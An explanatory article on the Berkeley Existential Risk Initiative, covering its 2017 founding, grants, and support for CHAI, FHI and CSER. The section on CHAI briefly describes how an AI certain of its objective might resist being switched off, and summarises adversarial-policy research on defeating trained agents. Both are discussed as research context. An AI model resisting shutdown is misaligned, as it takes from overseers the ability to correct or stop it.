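# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative: support for university research groups and Jaan Tallinn's early grants

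## What BERI is and why university researchers needed outside help

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free practical help to university research groups working on existential risk. It hires people, buys things and signs contracts for these groups when their universities would be slow to do so or could not. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had moved into AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm), founded it in 2017. Between 2017 and 2019 BERI also made grants to other charities, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and careers), puts BERI's income up to July 2022 at more than $7 million from Tallinn and roughly $10 million from everyone else.

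An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse that people survive but civilization never recovers from. The possible causes cited most often are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

In 2017 only a few university groups had existential risk as their main subject. The three that matter for BERI's early years are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell's group worked on making AI systems act on human values. The groups were small, and four years later CSER (2021) still had only about 30 staff, spread over pandemics, climate change and the effects of AI. They were not necessarily short of money, though. The *April 2017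 EA Newsletter* (2017) reported that FHI had received about £1.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker. But even a well-funded group could find it hard to get a web page fixed quickly, and BERI set out to help with this kind of problem.

### Why a university spends slowly

Taxpayers, donors, students or research funders attach conditions to most of a university's money, and the university must be able to show that it met them. Many of researchers' complaints follow from these requirements.

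University purchasing rules set who may approve a purchase, which suppliers the university uses, and the price above which someone must collect competing quotes. They are meant to stop professors from steering orders to friends' companies and to let auditors trace every payment. If a researcher needs a particular graphics card this week and the shop that has it in stock is not a registered supplier, the purchasing office has to register the shop before anyone can order, and the card may arrive after the researcher's deadline. Buying food is often harder. Sandwiches for a seminar cost little, but hospitality budgets are easy to abuse, so offices commonly want to know the purpose of the meal and who ate it.

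Hiring is even slower. A university with thousands of employees sorts posts into job grades, each with a pay range, so that people who do similar work earn similar money. This is a sensible protection for permanent employees. But if a lab wants a programmer for six weeks, somebody has to write a job description, place it in a grade and quite possibly advertise it, and the grade may pay well below what the programmer earns in industry. The lab can ask for a contractor instead, but then the university has to check that the person really counts as self-employed, because an employer who gets this wrong can owe back taxes. A department's own administrators might be able to do the job without any of this, but they only work until five.

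Indirect costs are the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration. Suppose the university's rate lets it charge 50 cents on top of each dollar that the lab spends. Of a $150,000 grant, the lab then spends $100,000, and $50,000 goes to the building, the library and the accountants. The lab really does use all of these, so the money is not simply lost. But it is an odd way to pay for a $2,000 illustrator who works from home and never enters the building. (A small charity has overheads too. Of the $403,890 that BERI sought in its first large application, about 40% was for its own core operations.)

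It is hard to say how much all this slows research down. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), the public note on the grant that followed that application, offers only an "impression" that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support, and BERI's staff reviewed the note before it was published. Researchers at many universities would probably agree with that impression. Somebody at BERI later asked in a forum post, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, whether existential risk research is special in this respect. The post suggested that people in this field might keep trying odd, unpublishable things that confuse university systems, but its author thought this unlikely. If that is right, the field faces the same hurdles as the rest of academia, and it got a BERI because some donors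 cared enough about the speed of its research to pay for one.

### The founding and the first grant

Critch, BERI's founder, had seen research from both inside and outside the university. His website lists a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, a part in founding the Center for Applied Rationality (a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills), work as an algorithmic stock trader, and then two years (2015 to 2017) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent AI safety organisation in Berkeley. In 2017 he joined CHAI, the group that became BERI's first client, as a research scientist. He therefore knew first hand what the group lacked, but he also judged BERI's usefulness to it as an insider.

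Critch incorporated BERI in February 2017. Its website was up by mid-March, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled mainly from BERI's own blog and reports. Critch ran the organisation as an unpaid executive director, with a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. He wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020. Critch remains its president as a volunteer, and his website lists his commitment as an hour a month in one place and an hour a week in another.

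BERI is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts charitable organisations from income tax and, as NYFA's *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQ* explains, lets donors deduct their gifts. A public charity draws its support from many sources, whereas a private foundation is typically funded by one family or company. In return, a charity must spend its money on charitable purposes and file a Form 990, a public yearly tax return that lists its income, spending and grants. These conditions are much looser than a university's, so a charity can choose its own suppliers, pay scales and working hours.

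Outside money came within weeks. Critch asked for $50,000, and on March 21, 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of small donors' money for projects that bear on the far future, paid BERI $14,838.02. Nick Beckstead, who chose the fund's grants and also worked at Open Philanthropy, gave his reasons in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017). He thought the idea made sense because a body independent of any university could serve several groups and move faster than any of them. He knew Critch and believed he could make it happen. He expected to get a sense of how much BERI had helped within a year or two, and he liked backing people to try reasonable ideas under those conditions. He also thought the grant was competitive with the alternatives.

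He acknowledged that he "did not check much" whether someone else could have paid for the project, because he saw himself as the natural first person to ask. As a result, what would have happened without the support went unexamined from the first grant. This was defensible for a five-figure sum, and BERI was a month old and had no record to inspect. He based the decision on the plausibility of the idea and on personal acquaintance.

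The amount was odd because it was all the money the fund had. *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017), the post that announced the grant to donors in April, gives February 28 as the launch date, so the fund was three weeks old when it paid. The rest of the $50,000 came from the EA Giving Group, another pool of donors, and from a personal donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. In the April post, Beckstead added that the split illustrated "complex issues of fungibility". He presumably meant that money from one source can replace money from another. If he could have found the full $50,000 elsewhere, the small donors to the new fund changed which account paid BERI but not how much it received.

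### The argument of the 2017 proposal

Later that spring or summer, BERI applied to Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to pay its core staff and hire people for CHAI, and it received the money in July. The application is the fullest early account of why an organization like BERI would be useful.

BERI expected to work mostly with universities because many of the researchers work there. It would help wherever it could lower a barrier to their research, though for the time being only in AI safety, the field its leaders knew. Potential partners would identify a gap in advance, and BERI would discuss with them whether it could fill it. Critch would then vet the task for impact and for "replaceability", meaning whether somebody else would do it if BERI did not, and would consult BERI's advisers.

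BERI said it could do better than a department office partly because it was small. Few people had to agree, so it could make decisions about money and staff quickly, which mattered most when a deadline was close. It also had few restrictions on what it could fund, so it could offer nearly any kind of help, including a typesetter for papers, a programmer to sort out conflicts between software packages, an illustrator, someone to book travel, and office snacks. A later call for applicants listed similar common requests: equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and hired experts.

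BERI could also hire more flexibly than a university. Its standard policy, which it described as "try before we buy", was to give a new employee or contractor smaller, low-investment projects, typically for two months, before offering anything that required much training or much of a researcher's attention. It expected to try a few people for some roles before finding one who was capable, reliable and communicative, and it budgeted for several trial periods per role. A university checks candidates before the appointment, through advertisements, grades and interviews, and afterwards finds the appointment awkward to undo. BERI could skip most of this checking because a bad hire would cost it about two months' pay.

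BERI also argued that academic careers discourage some useful work. Young academics need publications, and turning a lab's experimental code into a package that strangers can use takes weeks and adds little to a publication list, so a doctoral student has good reason to avoid it. A contractor who hopes to work in industry benefits from having built such a package. On this view, the work goes undone at universities because nobody there has a reason to do it, and money alone would not change that. This seems the most interesting part of BERI's case, since it would hold even at a university with a quick and generous purchasing office.

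BERI also hoped that its help would not only save researchers time but encourage them, by making them feel that "someone is going above and beyond to help you".

The argument has some weaknesses. An organisation that decides quickly because it is small has a reason not to grow, yet in the same proposal BERI hoped to build up enough contract staff to give researchers whatever help they might need. The two-month trials are also somewhat at odds with BERI's reason for wanting the money early, which was that it could hardly recruit good contractors without being able to promise them at least a year of work. BERI could try several people and then promise the good one a year, but it would need a reserve to make that promise, which makes the charity less nimble than it sounds.

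A charity with few restrictions also has few safeguards against waste, so it depends on the judgment of the people who run it. Critch seems to have had this in mind. Timelines Wiki lists two of his essays, from February and May 2017, on "deserving trust", by which he meant being worthy of other people's trust regardless of one's reputation. In October he included the idea in a post on BERI's blog about growth and ethics.

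BERI declined to predict its results because it was young and would mostly respond to requests. It expected its collaborators to end up "satisfied and supported", and "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators" it took their satisfaction as a useful proxy for success. Their satisfaction is evidence of lower existential risk only if the research BERI sped up actually lowers that risk, a question BERI had settled when it chose whom to help. The proxy has another weakness, which BERI did not mention. BERI's services were free, so a lab could be sincerely pleased with an illustrator's drawings that it would never have paid for.

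BERI planned to collect harder evidence: the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked, and perhaps estimates of the hours it saved researchers or the interruptions it prevented. It would share this with funders in confidence and keep it off its website. That is understandable, because the records would include refusals of named people, but it meant that outsiders could not check the claim.

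### One evening workshop

The proposal gives a small example of the difference. In 2017 CHAI held its first workshop, which it organised at short notice and partly outside office hours.

A researcher who needs someone to help at a workshop dinner might first ask the department's administrator, but she already has a full-time job and finishes work before the guests sit down. Paying her to stay means overtime and somebody's approval. A request for a temporary helper goes to the personnel office for a job description and a grade. If the department engages a freelance event coordinator instead, the purchasing office must set her up as a supplier and agree a contract before she starts. Each step is reasonable and might take days or a few weeks. But the workshop has a fixed date and the sum at stake is only a few evenings' pay, so a doctoral student will probably meet the caterers instead.

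CHAI turned to BERI, which hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, and paid her from its own funds. The university's hiring and purchasing rules did not apply to her, because she was not its employee and the money did not come from the university. Most of BERI's help works this way. An outside coordinator still has to work with the university's rooms, locks and fire regulations, and has to learn about them from somebody. Gianna Kone, the Berkeley administrator who supported Russell, wrote that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone thought that a standing partner who knew Berkeley's contacts and policies could be counted on to fill such gaps.

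Her statement is some evidence, because her own evening was at issue and she had no obvious reason to flatter a rival to her office. But BERI chose it for a funding application, and one workshop in BERI's first months cannot show how often such gaps occur.

### Fiscal sponsors, grantmakers and university staff

Readers who know American non-profits may take BERI for a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that receives and spends money for a project that has no legal entity of its own, usually for a fee. For example, three independent researchers who want to run a summer school might sign an agreement with an existing charity, because donors cannot deduct gifts to private individuals and founding a new charity takes months. According to *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, a notice from Convergence Analysis, a non-profit that offers the service, the sponsor holds the funds, provides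 contracts, lets the team pay its salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. Typical fees are 5% to 15% of revenue, and some sponsors control projects tightly while others leave them alone, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025).

The research groups that BERI helped in 2017 already had a legal home in their universities, but they wanted a way to get small, urgent things done without going through the university. BERI raised its own money and decided how to spend it. It calls a standing arrangement of this kind with a research group a "collaboration". The closest type of fiscal sponsorship is one described in the law firm Venable's *Fiscal Sponsorships Presentation* (2021), in which a project runs itself and contracts with a charity for bookkeeping, payroll and similar services.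 BERI's help also included engineers and illustrators, and BERI charged the researchers nothing.

A grant to a university research group normally passes through the university's accounts, which makes it subject to the university's purchasing rules, job grades and indirect costs. BERI instead gave the group what it would have spent the money on, such as a coordinator or a computer. University administrators have things that BERI's contractors lack, such as authority to sign for the university, access to its systems and the prospect of still being there in five years, so BERI could fill gaps around them but not replace them.

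The distinction between BERI and a fiscal sponsor has since become less clear. Open Philanthropy has recommended grants to BERI for the benefit of particular groups, including $59,400 for the InterACT Laboratory, which Anca Dragan led, and $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Paying BERI to support one named lab is very similar to giving to a sponsored project. The law is also much the same in both cases. NYLPI's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020) explains that donors may request that their gift go to a given project but may not direct it, because the charity must keep control of the money. BERI has continued to describe its main work as unblocking tasks that are difficult or impossible through university channels, but its April 2026 advertisement for a deputy director listed "fiscal sponsorship and grant management" among the duties.

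## Support for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded CHAI at UC Berkeley in 2016. It began with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates to August of that year. In 2020, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 30 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and a staff of five (Russell 2020, *Progress Report*). With so few staff, researchers were likely to do some of the administration themselves.

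The group works on what Russell calls the problem of control. Designers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, and if they get the objective wrong, the system will competently do the wrong thing. One of Russell's examples is a social media feed built to maximise engagement, which he blames for driving users towards extremes. CHAI wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and that treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it cannot reach the objective once it is off. But if the machine is unsure what its owner wants, it can treat the owner's attempt to switch it off as a sign that it is about to do something unwelcome, and allow it. Russell concedes that this solves only part of the problem, because a machine that wrongly believed it knew its owner's preferences could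 still resist.

Much of this work is mathematics, but CHAI also needed people to write software to test it, such as simulated worlds and programs that learn to act in them by copying human demonstrations.

### A workshop and a website

BERI had done two small jobs for CHAI before it applied to Open Philanthropy in 2017. For one, BERI's event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, covered the hours that Berkeley's staff could not at CHAI's first workshop, which about 30 people attended on May 5 and 6.

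The other job was CHAI's website, which Smitha Milli had built and maintained. She was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, and that same month she published a paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, as first author with three CHAI professors and students. BERI lent CHAI a professional web developer it had under contract. Anyone in the group could email him a request, and he usually handled it the same day. In a statement attached to BERI's application, Milli wrote that he was much faster than she had been and needed "almost no oversight", which left her more time to study AI.

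Milli was better placed than most to judge the help because she had done the job herself. But she did not estimate how many hours a week she had spent on the site, and CHAI paid nothing for the developer. BERI also described the arrangement as temporary while CHAI tried to hire its own contractor through the university, so CHAI's gain depends on how long the hiring took. If the university found someone within a month, BERI saved a student a few evenings of work. BERI did not ask its collaborators about its help more systematically until January 2022, when it ran an anonymous survey.

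Both jobs were easy to describe and easy to check. Anyone at CHAI could see whether the developer had corrected a page, even without knowing how he did it. Research software is harder to hand over, because explaining what the program should do can be half the work, and a subtle mistake may go unnoticed for months. BERI most wanted money for engineers, but the web developer's success was only weak evidence that an engineer would be equally useful.

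### The 2017 budget

BERI budgeted $162,490 for its core operations and $241,400 for CHAI contractors over eighteen months. Open Philanthropy granted the total, $403,890. The grant did not cover BERI's stretch goal of a further $245,810 for more contract work, some of it for researchers outside CHAI.

The core money would pay for a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager to handle payroll, donations and legal compliance, and a contract writer. For every dollar BERI planned to spend on people working for CHAI, it planned to spend 67 cents on itself. A university that adds 50 cents of indirect costs to each dollar would look cheaper.

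The comparison is a little unfair to BERI. Its core staff would find contractors, try them out and replace any who disappointed, and in a university department the researchers do much of that themselves. BERI was also only a few months old, and a new charity has to set up payroll and write policies however many clients it has. Most importantly, the core cost hardly depends on the amount of contract work. With the stretch money, BERI would have had $487,210 to spend on contractors with the same core staff, and its core cost would have fallen to 33 cents on the dollar. Because such a service gets cheaper as it takes on more clients, BERI had a financial reason to look beyond CHAI from the start.

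BERI did not count the time of its unpaid director, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. Even one day a week would come to 78 days over eighteen months, and BERI was trying to save researchers' time. The trade could still have been worthwhile. At $60 an hour, a guess at the average rate, $241,400 buys about 4,000 hours of contractors' time, or 500 working days. BERI would have made up for Critch's days if one in six of those hours saved a researcher an hour. The web developer probably did better than that, but an illustrator might not have if the researcher would otherwise have used a plain diagram.

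Before the grant, BERI had about $50,000 available, including a $5,000 loan that it had to repay within the year. Open Philanthropy gave it about eight times that amount to support one client, the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

### Why engineers came first

BERI wanted to fill six contract roles for CHAI, roughly in this order of priority:

- a machine learning engineer;
- a generalist for special projects, such as comparing design firms or finding comfortable desks;
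- an event coordinator;
- a typesetter for papers;
- a developer in Python, the programming language most AI researchers use;
- an illustrator.

It meant to move money freely between the roles if one proved more useful than another.

The engineer would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce other groups' published results in a form CHAI could use, write working programs for algorithms that existed only on paper, and measure which of several algorithms worked best. This work is useful to a lab but hard to publish. If a doctoral student spends two months getting another group's algorithm to run, she ends up with what that group already announced, and a conference is unlikely to accept a paper about it. But CHAI cannot tell whether its new method beats the old one until somebody gets the old one running. A contractor headed for industry, as BERI had argued, loses nothing by doing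 this work.

An outsider can also take over such a task without having followed the group's theory for years, because the published paper already describes what the program should do. That makes it a safer task for a newcomer on a two-month trial than a half-formed research idea.

### The later grants

In January 2019, around the end of the eighteen months, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, slightly more than BERI had budgeted in 2017 for all six roles. After speaking to various professors and students, Open Philanthropy believed that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. The professors and students knew the work well, but almost any lab would probably welcome a free engineer, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that engineers were the best use of the money. BERI could hire "temporarily or permanently", so the grant could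 fund longer-term staff than the stopgap who had looked after the website.

A larger grant followed in November 2019, according to the date in a copy of Open Philanthropy's records. It was $705,000 over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, noted that the grant would pay for BERI to hire machine learning researchers for one year and would support CHAI for two. The change from "engineers" to "researchers" may be loose wording. If it was deliberate, it weakens part of BERI's original case, since researchers want publications as much as doctoral students do. The remaining reasons to hire them through BERI would be the university's slowness and its pay grades.

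In July 2021 Open Philanthropy also recommended $70,000 through BERI for the BASALT competition, in which entrants built AI systems that learned from human feedback in the video game Minecraft. Open Philanthropy hoped the contest would draw more researchers to this kind of learning. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) lists Russell and his CHAI colleagues Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan among the people behind the contest.

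Open Philanthropy recommended the largest single grant, $1,126,160, apparently in February 2022. It was for BERI to help set up a computing cluster for CHAI's own use, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. BERI's earlier support had covered much smaller needs, such as typesetters and snacks. An outside charity can order a cluster quickly, but the cluster needs a room, electricity and cooling for years, and the host institution has to provide most of that.

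Open Philanthropy then recommended $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing, and had raised this to $1,050,000 by May 2025. CHAI usually took around seven interns a year, according to *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a profile from about 2020 by the charity adviser Founders Pledge. They included students and people in technical jobs who wanted to move into AI safety. At seven interns a year, the original grant comes to about $36,000 per intern and the larger one to $75,000. Stipends are unlikely to have doubled, so CHAI was probably taking more interns or giving them much more computing power.

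Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.5 million to BERI for CHAI, counting the larger intern grant and excluding the competition. Other donors gave through both the university and BERI. In December 2020 CHAI (2020) announced that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had taken over from BERI the distribution of Jaan Tallinn's money, had given $799,000 to CHAI through the university's foundation and $247,000 to BERI for its work with CHAI. About three-quarters of the fund's money went through Berkeley, which is roughly what one would expect if BERI supplemented the university's budget, since the university pays professors and doctoral students in any case.

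### Who the engineers were and what they built

Steven Wang and Cody Wild probably held some of these jobs, though this is a guess from dates and job titles, and the university may have employed one or both of them. Both appear in CHAI's output within months of the January 2019 grant. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, calls each of them a research engineer, a title that fits the grant, but does not name their employer. He notes that Wang was leaving for a master's degree at ETH Zurich and Wild for Google Research. At least one engineer elsewhere did work for BERI, by his own account. The Sony AI staff profile *Austin Hoag* lists him as a former BERI machine learning engineer who wrote open-source software for AI safety and fairness, apparently for a group at the University of Massachusetts.

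Wang's main contribution was a software library called imitation, which CHAI (2019) released in July 2019 as the work of Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer. It contains tested versions of algorithms that learn from demonstrations. GAIL, for example, trains one program to imitate a human demonstrator and another to tell the two apart, and rewards the first when the second mistakes its behaviour for the human's. Another algorithm, AIRL, works similarly but is also designed to recover the goal behind the demonstrator's behaviour, which is closer to CHAI's interest in what people want. Building the library was almost exactly the task BERI had described in 2017, which was to reproduce published methods in a form that CHAI could use.

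The library also lasted, and a paper about it, *imitation: Clean Imitation Learning Implementations*, appeared in 2022 with ten authors, including Wang and Russell, according to the library's entry on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Wang also helped write seals, a set of test environments for algorithms of this kind.

Wild was more directly involved in the research. With Gleave, Russell and three others she wrote *Adversarial Policies*, which ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted for 2020. The team took simulated robots that played competitive games well, such as blocking a runner, and trained an opponent against them. The opponent learned to win by moving in strange ways that made the other robot stumble, often without playing the game normally. Russell counts the work among CHAI's notable results because the defeated robots had seemed reliable under the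 usual tests. Wild also co-wrote *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, on whether a trained network divides into separable parts. With Wang and ten others, she wrote a 2021 paper comparing ways of preparing images for programs that learn by imitation.

This record fits BERI's theory less neatly than the library alone would suggest. BERI had argued that academics would neglect software because it earned them no publications. But Gleave, who helped write the library, was a doctoral student, and the library eventually led to a paper. The engineers also became authors. Perhaps CHAI mainly gained a few extra colleagues who could program well and were willing to spend more time on it than a student could, rather than a separate class of people who did unrewarded work. Wild later went to industry, as BERI had expected of its contractors, but Wang went back to university.

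It is hard to say how much of this was due to Open Philanthropy's money. *Adversarial Policies* had six authors, including Wild, and the first version of the library had three, including Wang. The students might have finished either project without Wild and Wang's help, but it would have taken longer.

### Paid by BERI, directed by CHAI

The web developer took requests by email and decided for himself how to carry them out, unlike an engineer who sits with a research group for a year. In July 2022, Bernath (2022) wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* that everyone BERI had hired in the three years since he arrived was "embedded at some particular research group". They had no part in running BERI. In practice, then, the group chose the engineer's tasks and judged the results, while BERI signed the contract, paid the salary and could end the job.

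This division is convenient as long as everyone is content. BERI's staff could not easily tell whether a learning algorithm was good, so they had to rely on the group's opinion, and the group had little reason to complain about a mediocre engineer who cost it nothing. A two-month trial catches the worst cases, but a merely adequate engineer could stay for as long as the grant lasted. A lab paying from its own budget would probably be less patient.

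American authorities decide whether a worker is an employee or a contractor partly by who controls how the work is done. In 2017 BERI described all its CHAI roles as contract positions, which suits an illustrator who works from home but is much less suitable for an engineer if a professor directs the work every day. By moving the job out of the university, BERI avoided Berkeley's job grades and advertisements, but it became responsible for classifying the worker correctly.

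Complaints are more awkward to handle. BERI's *Transparency* page, which lists its governing documents, includes a code of conduct for employees and contractors. According to the page, anyone who feels harassed by a BERI employee, contractor, board member or other representative can write to the executive director, or complain anonymously to John Ford, a professional mediator whom BERI does not employ. This is more than many charities of its size offer. But a Berkeley professor is not normally a representative of BERI. Unless BERI's full policy covers more people, an engineer would have to take a complaint about a CHAI supervisor to the university, which is not his employer. Interns are in the weakest position, because they stay for a short time and may need a reference from the person they would be complaining about.

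Ownership of the code follows the same split. Under American copyright law, an employer owns the programs its employees write for their jobs, while a contractor usually keeps the rights unless a written agreement transfers them. Wang's part of the library therefore belonged by default to BERI if it employed him, and to Wang if he was a contractor. Berkeley's rules for students and staff would govern what Gleave wrote, so the library could have three owners. The code for the library and for seals is in CHAI's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Ecosyste.ms therefore connects it with CHAI. Managing the code there does not establish who holds the copyright.

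BERI lists no policy on software among its governing documents, but a sentence in each contract would be enough to settle who owns it. Ownership hardly matters for the library, because CHAI released it for public use and anyone may build on it. A dispute would arise only if somebody wanted to change the licence or sell a closed version. The computing cluster is a better reason to put the terms in writing. If BERI bought the machines itself, it presumably owned them until it gave them to the university, and until then it had to account for equipment in someone else's building.

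### The founder's post at CHAI

Critch was BERI's executive director from its first year until early 2020, when, according to the EA Forum's entry on BERI, he announced changes to its board and staff and Bernath took over. For much of that time he also worked for CHAI, BERI's main client, though sources differ on when he started there. His website lists him as joining CHAI as a research scientist in 2017. His previous employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced only in March 2018 that he had accepted a position as CHAI's first research scientist, and Timelines Wiki uses that date. The institute added that he had been on leave to help launch both CHAI and BERI, so he may have been working at CHAI for some time before he formally changed jobs.

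Whichever date is right, Critch was involved with CHAI when BERI applied for its first large grant, and he was on CHAI's staff when BERI received $955,000 for CHAI in 2019. In the 2017 application, BERI called him a full-time AI safety researcher and did not say where he worked. Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew of his involvement, since it had funded CHAI's launch and its employee Nick Beckstead knew Critch personally. An outside reader would not have learned of it from the published documents.

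Critch took no salary from BERI, so its grants did not enrich him directly, and he could not have steered the CHAI money to a rival group because the funder had already chosen CHAI. His conflict of interest was in smaller decisions. He vetted requests for their impact and for whether somebody else would meet them, and some came from people he saw every day and wrote papers with. For instance, he co-wrote *Clusterability in Neural Networks* with Wild and Russell, so if BERI was paying Wild, Critch was benefiting from its help as a researcher. This was not necessarily improper, since the grant was meant to help CHAI's researchers and he was one of them. But he was badly placed to decide that a colleague's request was not worth the money, or to tell a funder that the engineers had made little difference.

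His double role also helped, because he knew which of CHAI's problems were real, and a stranger might have taken months to find out. For a charity with a part-time staff and one large client, that knowledge was probably more useful in the first year than independence would have been.

BERI's formal safeguard is a conflict-of-interest policy in its bylaws. Such policies usually require a board member to declare an interest and stay out of the vote. That works for decisions such as whether to accept a grant, but does little for a request for an afternoon of an engineer's time, which never reaches a board. Critch's October 2017 blog post on growth and ethics also dealt with oversight, judging by the full title listed on Timelines Wiki.

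The change of director in 2020 helped more. Critch stayed at CHAI, where Tech Policy Press' *Andrew Critch* lists him as a research scientist who also runs a small video game company, and remained at BERI only as a volunteer. From then on, the person at BERI who handled CHAI's requests did not work at CHAI. To loosen the tie further, Open Philanthropy had by then also recommended $150,000 in general support, separate from the CHAI money, so that BERI could find other groups to work with.

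## Support for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge

When BERI applied to Open Philanthropy in 2017, it wanted most of the money for its neighbour CHAI, but it also expected to help the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford within a year. BERI wrote that FHI had expressed interest and that "a few small projects" were in development. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's director of research, contributed a sentence hoping that "we at Oxford might benefit" as BERI grew. His statement is evidence only of demand, whereas Milli and Kone, writing from Berkeley for the same application, described help that CHAI had already received.

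*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, quotes a tribute by Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder and director, to its administrators. One was a Yale law graduate who came over to volunteer and at first did the lowest-level office tasks. Another was an Andrew, presumably the research director Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who worked through his in-tray at weekends in timed bursts. He probably knew what support he lacked, and BERI wanted to relieve people in his position.

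### The two institutes

Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with money from the technology writer James Martin. In the early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to win academic grants. Money became easier to find after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI that is much more capable than people. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic FHI had around 40 staff, who worked on AI safety, AI governance, engineered pandemics and the question of which problems matter most for the long-term future. It was so short of space that some people had to stand at research meetings.

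The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, later BERI's largest donor, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists biological risks, extreme environmental risks and AI among the centre's subjects. CSER had close ties to FHI, whose administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to set up the centre and became its first executive director. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), the two institutes were approaching United Nations departments together that year.

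The directors of FHI and CSER had very different amounts of power. Bostrom was a professor who had built his own institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts on the EA Forum as Sean_o_h, recalls that he was nowhere near a professorship when he took the Cambridge job, and that CSER already had a senior board of professors, mostly from outside the field. He could not run CSER as Bostrom ran FHI, and in 2015 he considered resigning.

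### What BERI did for them

BERI went on to work with both institutes. *Mission* (2021), a page on BERI's website, listed FHI and CSER alongside CHAI as research groups it collaborated with. Its work for them is much less clear than its work for CHAI, and it is hard to establish whom it hired for them, what it bought and when.

There is little early evidence about BERI's support for either institute. Timelines Wiki covers BERI up to April 2018 and lists no work for them. But it also omits the web developer and event coordinator that BERI provided for CHAI, so it could easily have missed small jobs at Oxford too. Money may have been a limit at first, because BERI's first large grant left nothing for other groups. In December 2017 BERI received two unrestricted donations of $100,000 each, which it could spend on any group.

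Roxanne Heston connects BERI with FHI in that first year. She was BERI's coordinator at the CHAI workshop in May 2017, and she appears in Sandberg's photograph of the team behind FHI's Governance of AI Program, which began the same year. She may just have taken a job there, and nothing in the caption connects her post with BERI. But her link to both groups suggests that the field was small and that FHI could have heard about BERI's services from someone who had worked for it.

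In a post that seems to date from 2020, BERI put its administrative and operational support for groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge since 2017 at over $1 million. This is the only cost figure, and it isn't broken down by university, so the British share must be a guess. If BERI spent the $241,400 it had budgeted for CHAI's contractors in 2017, the $250,000 it received for engineers in 2019 and a quarter of the later two-year grant of $705,000, CHAI would account for about $670,000. That would leave over $330,000, or about $110,000 a year, for all the other groups. If BERI did not count engineers as "administrative and operational" support, the remainder could be two or three times as large.

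Even the larger guess is small beside FHI's own income. In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13,428,434 for FHI over three years, or about £4.5 million a year. If FHI had received the whole $110,000, it would have added roughly 2% to that. BERI's help could still have been worth more than it cost, because a few thousand pounds available immediately may be more useful than a larger sum that arrives in six months. Only someone at FHI or CSER could confirm this. The best candidates are the people who answered BERI's January 2022 survey, but they answered anonymously and BERI removed identifying details from their comments, so a reader cannot tell which came from Oxford or Cambridge. "Cambridge" in BERI's later records may not mean CSER, since BERI also supported a separate project there under David Krueger, a machine learning researcher.

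### An American charity in England

Helping a British university raises practical problems that BERI did not have at Berkeley. California is normally eight hours behind England, so when someone in Berkeley starts work at nine, it is five in the afternoon in Oxford. CHAI's web developer usually answered requests the same day, but an Oxford researcher who asked for something in the morning might not get it until the next day. BERI could avoid this delay by finding a contractor in England, but it would have to choose and try out that person from a distance. In 2017 BERI offered its event coordinator only in the San Francisco Bay Area.

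British employment law generally protects people who work in Britain, wherever their employer is, so a research assistant in Oxford paid from California is still entitled to at least 5.6 weeks of paid holiday a year and usually to a workplace pension. BERI could have kept its two-month trials, because in those years British employees gained general protection against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. But to employ someone, it would normally have had to register with the British tax authority and run a payroll there, or pay a specialist firm to act as the employer. Hiring a freelancer is simpler, since freelancers send invoices and pay their own tax. But British courts, like American ones, decide whether someone is an employee by looking at how they actually work, so BERI could not safely have treated an assistant who came in every day for a year as a freelancer.

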